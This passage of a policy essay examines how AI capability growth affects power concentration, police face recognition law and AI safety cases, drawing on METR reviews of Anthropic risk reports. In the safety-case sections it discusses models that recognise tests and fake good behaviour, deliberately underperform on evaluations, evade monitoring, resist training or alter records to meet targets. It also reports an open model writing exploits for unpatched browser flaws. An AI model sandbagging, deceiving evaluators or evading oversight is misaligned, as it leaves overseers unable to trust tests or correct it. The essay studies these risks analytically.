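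Citizens could use such models to challenge officials' mistakes. Someone who received a Robodebt notice could have a model check the calculation, and it would probably spot the flaw in averaging a year's income. A legal aid office could check thousands of notices this way and take the pattern of errors to a court or a newspaper.

*AI-tocracy* is itself an example of outsiders using AI to examine a government. Its four authors labelled 13,000 software products by hand, then trained a neural network to sort the rest by purpose and customer. This helped them document how police across China bought surveillance technology and how the purchases affected its suppliers.

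### Whether the lead or the general level matters

Falling prices help everyone, including those who already have the most. Suppose a ministry spends $1 billion on AI and a newspaper spends $10,000. After a 13-fold fall in price, each can do 13 times as much as before, but the ministry can still do 100,000 times as much as the newspaper. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) makes a similar point about companies in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. He thinks open rivals threaten leading developers less than it appears, because the leading developers' models are also becoming cheaper at any given level of performance.

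Whether the ministry's advantage matters depends on the task. Checking a benefit calculation has a fixed difficulty, so once the newspaper's model can do it, the ministry gains nothing there from having a better one. Breaking into a computer network is a contest, and the defender may need a model about as good as the attacker's. People who expect AI to spread power tend to think of tasks with a fixed difficulty, while those who fear a coup tend to think of contests.

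In a contest, a lead of four months may be long enough to do lasting damage. The same lead is a larger gap in capability when progress is fast, since models improve more in four months. The usual comparisons rely on models whose results are public, so a company may have a longer lead with a model it has not released.

The supply of new open models could also end. The best ones come mostly from a few Chinese companies, such as Moonshot and Z.ai, which could stop publishing them if their owners or government wanted them to. People could keep the copies they had already downloaded, but those copies would fall further behind newer models every month.

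### Whether citizens gain as much as officials

How much power people gain from the same software depends on what other resources they have. A protester could use face recognition to identify a police officer who hit someone, and the officer could use it to identify the protester. But the police also have street cameras, millions of custody photographs and the authority to make arrests. The protester gains much less unless a court will hear the complaint or a newspaper will publish it.

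Officials can also withhold information citizens need. Beraja and colleagues could trace police purchases only because China's Ministry of Finance kept a database of government contracts. If a government closed such a database, better AI would not replace it. Rules that make governments publish their contracts, explain their decisions and answer in court become more valuable as AI improves, because more people can use the information. These rules also help answer Seth Lazar's question of whether the people who exercise power have the right to it.

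Better technology sometimes helps citizens more than the authorities. *AI-tocracy* cites several studies in which the spread of social media helped protest movements. Governments then learned to censor and monitor the same networks, so an early gain for citizens may not last. With AI the order could be reversed, if police adopt it first and citizens learn to use it later.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that the speed of AI's effects depends more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly models improve. The British police's slow replacement of their biased face recognition algorithm supports this view. If it is right, a company that built a far better model could not quickly turn it into political power, because it would have to fit the model into armies, ministries and businesses that have their own rules and habits.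 Other institutions would then have time to respond. The paper calls society's resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI.

However, delay protects people only if those in power move no faster than the institutions meant to restrain them. Chinese police increased their purchases within three months of local unrest. The US Supreme Court decided Okello Chatrie's case about phone location data seven years after the robbery that led to it. A government that feels threatened may adopt AI quickly, while courts take as long as usual to reach a decision.

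### When wider access makes misuse easier

Giving everyone access to strong models weakens the objection that a few people control them, but strengthens the objection that criminals and terrorists can use them. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability, and noted that people can remove these models' safeguards.

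When developers of the Firefox browser repair a security flaw, the repair can become public before users receive the update. In a test by Epoch AI, listed in *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 read such repairs, identified the flaws, and wrote programs that could attack people who had not yet updated. It did this for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers could use the same model to find flaws, but they would also have to get every update to users before someone attacked.

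The objections that AI concentrates power and that it spreads power too widely both grow with capability. Suppose one person in a million would use a strong model to attack a power grid. If only five people control the model, almost certainly none of them would, and the main worry is what those five might do to everyone else. If 50 million people have the model, about 50 would try. Not all of them would succeed, but each improvement in the model would help them, just as it would give the five more power if only they controlled it.

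A government worried about misuse might license strong models and limit who can have them, but it would then be deciding who holds the power, and would probably include itself. It might instead require developers to publish their models to keep power from concentrating, but then nobody could stop people from misusing the copies.

Publishing capable models would also remove one restraint on the government. The US Department of War had to bargain with Anthropic because Anthropic controlled Claude and could refuse to let it be used for mass surveillance. If the department could download an equally good model, a company's refusal would no longer restrain it, though officials would still have to obey the law.

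Davidson and his colleagues suggest sharing powerful capabilities among several institutions, which would avoid some of the conflict. For example, a legislature, courts and independent auditors could have models as good as the executive's without everyone else having them. This would work only if those institutions were really independent, which they are not in a one-party state.

Developers could also give a new model to the people who defend hospitals, banks and power grids before releasing it to the public. How much time this gives defenders depends on how soon someone publishes an equally good open model. In October 2026, open models were six to seven months behind in hacking ability, according to Epoch AI, so defenders would have about half a year to find and fix the flaws the new model could exploit.

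## What the division means for safety arguments

Arguments that an AI system is safe can also weaken as the system improves. If a developer argues that a model is too weak to do serious harm, each more capable version undermines the argument. If the developer argues that the model behaves well, it is harder to predict how an improvement will affect the argument. A regulator who accepts either argument needs to know whether that argument will hold for the next model.

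### Four ways to argue that a system is safe

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Six British industries use safety cases. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains how an AI developer could write one for a system that might cause a catastrophe. It sorts the possible arguments into four classes and explains them using the example of a robber and a diamond.

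| Argument | Why the robber won't steal the diamond | What the developer claims |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The robber is an infant | The system can't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting |
| Control | The robber is in jail | The system can't cause a catastrophe while the safeguards hold |
| Trustworthiness | The robber doesn't steal | The system could cause a catastrophe but won't |
| Deference | The head of the security service says the diamond is secure | Credible AI advisers say the system is safe |

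Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these arguments in roughly this order as AI becomes more powerful. Control arguments rest on outside safeguards such as monitoring, so they weaken as systems get better at evading those safeguards. Deference arguments depend on a trustworthiness argument, because they work only if someone has already shown that the AI advisers are honest.

### How an inability argument expires

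An inability argument has six premises, in slightly simplified form:

1. Testers have listed ways in which the system, or someone using it, could cause a catastrophe.
2. The testers are about as good at thinking of such ways as users and the system itself.
3. A system that can't do certain harmless test tasks can't carry out anything on the list.
4. This system can't do the test tasks, even after training on them.
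5. The training would have brought out the ability if the system had it.
6. The system won't gain the ability while it is in use.

If all six premises are true, the system can't cause the catastrophe. The premise that the system can't do the test tasks is the one that can become false over time, because it describes one model and the next may pass. Clymer and colleagues rate this kind of argument as strong for weak systems but expect it to fail before AI can do half of a large economy's mental work. A system that capable could probably also earn money and copy itself across the internet, which is one of the dangers on their list.

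Greater capability also makes other premises harder to defend. A stronger system might think of a plan that the testers missed, or deliberately do badly on the tests. Training it on worked examples of the test tasks should reveal most hidden abilities, but a sufficiently advanced system might resist the training.

A system that passes the tests isn't necessarily dangerous. One example test requires it to answer more than half of a set of questions about biological weapons correctly, which is far easier than making a weapon. But if a system passes, its developer can no longer use these tests to argue that it isn't capable enough to be dangerous, and needs harder tests or a different argument.

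METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had this difficulty in June 2026 when it tried to find an upper limit to Claude Mythos 5's abilities. It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish a limit without more hard tasks (METR, 2026). It still thought the model was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, though part of its evidence came from Anthropic and from trends in earlier models. By November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the relevant abilities were also getting harder to measure.

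Developers can allow for later progress by showing a margin of safety, meaning that the system is still far from the dangerous ability. If capability grows at a steady rate, the margin can be converted into time:

t = d × log₂(D / C)

Here C is the longest job the system can do, measured by how long it would take a person, D is the length of job at which the danger begins, and d is the time C takes to double. Suppose, with invented figures, that C is 20 hours, D is 160 hours and d is four months. C must double three times to reach D, so the argument lasts a year. If progress is twice as fast, it lasts six months. If the tests also missed half of the system's ability, so that C is already 40 hours, it lasts four months.

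The same reasoning applies to protections that depend on practical difficulty. Justice Alito observed in *Jones* that the police lacked the staff to follow everyone. This was an inability argument for privacy, and it no longer held once police could track people by GPS.

### What METR agreed to

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models as of July and rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

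Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that rating for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

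Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines several classes of argument. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards are at least somewhat likely to limit the damage if such misalignment exists. The reviewers relied mainly on the models' limits, so their agreement gives little assurance about models without those limits. The models were three months old when the review came out, and Anthropic released newer ones the following month.

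A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had agreed that the risk was low, partly for a similar reason, the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4. Both judgments may have been correct, since both generations of models may have been too weak to cause a catastrophe. But they are poor evidence about a third generation, which may be capable enough to cause one.

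The inability argument has grown weaker for another danger, that AI will automate AI research and speed it up beyond anyone's control. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this claim. The model had reached the top of the scale on most relevant tests, so Anthropic judged its abilities mainly from a survey of 16 staff.

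In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the uncertainty is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

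Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects the acceleration. Anthropic said it had relied on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

Counting expectations is sensible because a developer that waits for proof may get it too late, especially when the best tests no longer distinguish one model from the next. The acceleration also means that every other inability argument stops holding sooner. Anthropic's August report came six months after its February report. At twice the earlier rate, as much progress happens between reports six months apart as used to happen in a year.

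### Whether good behaviour carries over

A trustworthiness argument can still hold when a system becomes more capable, because greater capability doesn't by itself make the system less trustworthy. The argument has two main premises. The first is that reliable tests in a wide variety of circumstances show the system behaving in a way that rules out catastrophe, such as always following the developer's rules. The second is that the system will continue to behave that way in use.

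More capable models may help with both premises. A model that understands instructions better will break fewer rules by accident, and it may cope better with situations its developers did not foresee. But more capable models don't reliably do better on tests of behaviour, and a new model has had new training, so the developer has to establish its honesty again.

Greater capability can make safety harder to demonstrate, because passing a test is weaker evidence once a model can recognise that it is being tested, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. METR (2026) raised this concern in March about Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's August report lists it among the limitations.

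Part of the evidence that a weak model is trustworthy therefore depends on its inability to keep up a deception, which is why developers can believe what they see in tests. Once a model can keep one up, they lose both the argument that it can't do harm and the argument that its record shows it won't. Anthropic relies partly on such a record, citing experience with earlier models in its report as evidence about the current ones. It also acknowledges there that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

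Rare failures are a problem even if models never recognise tests. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent tests, typical of how customers will use the model, and sees no serious failure. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, which is up to 300 serious failures a day if customers use the model a million times a day. If the next model is so useful that customers use it 10 million times a day, the same test result would be consistent with up to 3,000 failures a day. The developer would need 100,000 tests without a serious failure to keep the upper bound at 300 a day, and still more if customers trusted the new model with more important work.

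Trustworthiness is still the better argument to develop, because it can in principle hold however capable a system becomes. But Clymer and colleagues think that showing an advanced system is not faking good behaviour will probably require fundamental research advances. Inability arguments may stop holding before those advances arrive.

### Rules that outlast better software

Arguments for caution can also weaken as systems improve. In 2018, British campaigners called police face recognition "staggeringly inaccurate", which was a good reason to stop it then but would be a much weaker one in London today. The reason for Amodei's refusal on autonomous weapons could weaken in the same way, but not the reason for his refusal on mass surveillance.

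The same applies to laws. Suppose a law lets the police use live cameras only if they produce fewer than one false alert per 100,000 faces. The rule is useful because anyone with access to the records can check compliance, and it gives companies a reason to fix their products. But the Metropolitan Police's cameras already produce about a third as many false alerts as this limit. Under this law, any force that met the standard could scan everyone in the country every day.

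A legislature can instead restrict what the police may look for, cap how many people they may scan, or specify who must approve a scan, and these rules stay just as strict when the software improves.

The European Union's AI Act contains both kinds of rule. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, which include most remote face recognition, to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy". Article 5 forbids anyone to build a face recognition database by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet, as Clearview AI did. It also forbids live face recognition by police in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a listed serious crime. Even then, national law must allow the use, a judge or independent authority must normally approve it beforehand, and the police must limit the time, the area and the people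 they look for. A police force in the EU probably could not have run the Croydon cameras as the Met did, however few mistakes the cameras made.

Article 5's prohibitions have applied since February 2, 2025. The accuracy requirement was due to follow in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it for systems such as face recognition until as late as December 2027.

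Even Article 5 of the EU AI Act rests partly on concerns about errors. It bans software that infers people's emotions at work or in school, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble justifies this by citing doubts about whether the software works and the power that employers and schools have over people. If the software became reliable, employers could fairly say that those doubts no longer applied. The concern about power would be stronger, because a manager who could read every employee's feelings would have more power over them.

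Rules that limit what a system may be used for have weaknesses too. They don't reduce errors, so a judge could approve a search for a murderer and the police could still arrest someone who looks like him. They can also keep blocking a use after it has become safe. Britain's proposed law would combine tests for bias with a limit on purpose, which is sensible if the limit is strict enough to make a difference. A legislature can put an expiry date on the accuracy standard, so that it tightens as the software improves, and keep the limits on purpose until someone makes a case for changing them.

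### Whether critics are shifting their ground

Defenders of a technology may suspect bad faith when critics complain about errors for years and then complain about power once engineers have fixed the errors. If the critics would have objected regardless, the engineers wasted their time trying to satisfy them.

Critics can fairly be accused of shifting ground if they said that accuracy was the only problem, or if they insist that the total case against the system is just as strong after a large part of it has been answered. The accusation is unfair to critics who objected from the start to both the system's errors and the dangers of an accurate version. Selinger and Hartzog, for example, complained in 2020 about wrongful arrests and also warned that accurate software might be more dangerous. Fixing the errors would answer their first objection but not their second.

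Critics can protect themselves from the charge by stating both objections in advance and saying what would make them withdraw each one. A campaigner might say in 2026: "We will stop citing misidentification if independent tests find fewer than one false alert per 100,000 faces in every ethnic group. We will stop citing mass surveillance if the law caps the number of faces scanned and the police keep to the cap." The police would then know which objection each improvement would remove, and everyone could see whether the campaigner kept the promise.

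Some people will never withdraw an objection, such as Sparrow's view that a robot should not choose whom to kill. They should also say this, so that engineers don't try to satisfy them by making weapons more accurate.

Developers are open to the same charge. A company may say that its model is safe because it is weak, then because the company watches it, then because it is honest. Clymer and colleagues described this progression in 2024, so it need not be a sign of bad faith. But a company should say in advance which test result would end its inability argument, and what evidence it would need before relying on the next one. Changing the test as the model approaches it makes that promise less useful. Anthropic's August report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research as a change from the previous report. The update may have had good technical reasons, but outsiders can judge them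 only if they can compare the models with both thresholds.

### Whether safety work makes the eventual failure worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that a safety measure that works only temporarily may be a loss, though it has so far counted as a gain. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be wrong to give it to her, because it won't prevent the fall but will let her climb higher first, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones.

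Their argument about AI has the same four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to occur. For AI, they define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
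4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

The argument's conclusion is that we should not provide safety measures for AI. Cappelen and colleagues find this highly implausible and present the argument as a puzzle about which premise to give up. They add that the argument does not apply to sterilising surgical instruments or locking a door, because neither allows the danger to grow.

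One reply, called optimism, is that failure isn't certain. Suppose that without safety measures, AI will certainly cause a disaster that kills 10,000 people. With them, AI will become more powerful and might instead cause a disaster that kills 100,000. Safety measures then reduce expected deaths if they keep the chance of the larger disaster below 10%. If that disaster would kill a million people, the chance would have to be below 1%.

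Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve this fast. Safety measures depend on fallible people, such as programmers and regulators. Near-perfect safety needs precision, whereas a powerful system can do enormous damage by acting at random. They think using AI to improve safety wouldn't solve this, because the balance between harm and protection would fluctuate, and one bad period could be enough. These are good reasons to expect safety to be difficult, but they don't make failure certain. The climber in the story never stops, but people could also stop building stronger systems before one fails.

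Another reply is that people can limit the damage when a system fails. The paper answers that measures which soften failures may also change when they happen, and that uncertainty about timing raises the expected damage if damage rises steeply with power. Suppose the damage is the square of a system's power. A failure at power 5 does 25 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely to come at 2 or 8, the average power is still 5, but the average damage is 34. The paper concedes that some measures both prevent and soften failures, like handles on a rock face that make climbing easier and give a falling climber something to grab.

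The most persuasive reply concerns what happens after the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who will attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, where only the village can be saved. Saving it means the first deadly attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but total deaths fall from 432,000 to 430,000. They present this as a challenge to the third premise, but it seems to count more directly against the second, because a worse first failure goes with a better overall outcome.

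They respond that an AI catastrophe isn't certain in this way, and that a small early disaster might lead people to prevent a large one. That is possible, but the argument then depends on a political prediction that the early disaster would stop or slow the climb. If companies carry on after 10,000 deaths, withholding safety measures adds those deaths to any that a later disaster causes.

The third premise is also false for some safety measures. A rule that stops training when a model reaches a dangerous capability limits how powerful a system can be when it fails. Cappelen and colleagues themselves mention bans on some research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument. Their argument is strongest against measures that make a system just safe enough to sell while leaving its worst failures in place. Fewer everyday mistakes can increase investment and trust,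 much as better accuracy made it easier to defend more police cameras. Funders of safety research can therefore ask whether it would let a developer build a more powerful system, and whether it would still work on that system.

### A procedure for deciding

A welfare agency that wants to use an AI agent to look for overpaid benefits should first list the objections, with help from people who aren't already in favor of using it. Clymer and colleagues recommend that independent experts prepare a "risk case" against a system for the regulator to consider alongside the developer's safety case, as in a trial. Claimants' lawyers could prepare the risk case here, since they know how earlier schemes went wrong.

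The agency should then classify each objection, say what evidence would change the classification, and decide when to review it. Its list might include these entries.

| Objection | Class at the start | Evidence that would change it | When to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will accuse people who owe nothing | Shrinking | Random rechecks find that total false accusations rise with each better version, because the agency checks more people | Before each new version |
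| Staff will approve its findings without reading them | Turning | Staff catch the same share of planted errors however good the agent becomes | Before each new version |
| It will let officials search everyone's bank records | Growing | A law caps the number of searches, and audits show that the cap holds | When searches reach half the cap |
| People will not know why they owe money | Constant | Better models write notices that claimants understand and that match the real calculation, which would make it shrinking | Every year |
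| It might alter records to meet a target | Unknown | Tests of several models, with the same training, show whether attempts and successes rise with capability | When it can do jobs twice as long as before |

An objection's class helps the agency choose a remedy. The agency can address the first objection by requiring a measured error rate before launch. The objection about bank records needs a legal limit before launch, because officials will be reluctant to give up a tool that has started to work. If nobody knows how an objection will change, the agency should start with permissions it can withdraw, such as letting the agent read records but not edit them. The agency must still compare the harms with the money it would recover and the mistakes its staff make now.

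Every entry needs both a capability level and a review deadline, with the review triggered by whichever is reached first. A deadline alone can come too late when progress speeds up, as Anthropic's six-month reports show. A capability level alone may never trigger a review if the tests can no longer measure the model, as METR found with Claude Mythos 5. The reviewer also needs access to the evidence and the power to suspend the system. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about accelerating research, so the public could not fully check METR's conclusions.

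Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking whether a safety case still holds, and regulators to revoke approval as soon as new evidence invalidates it. The agency could go further and let its approval lapse automatically if no review happens by the set date. Otherwise the agency could keep using the agent based on tests of an older model, and the claimants would bear the consequences of the delay.
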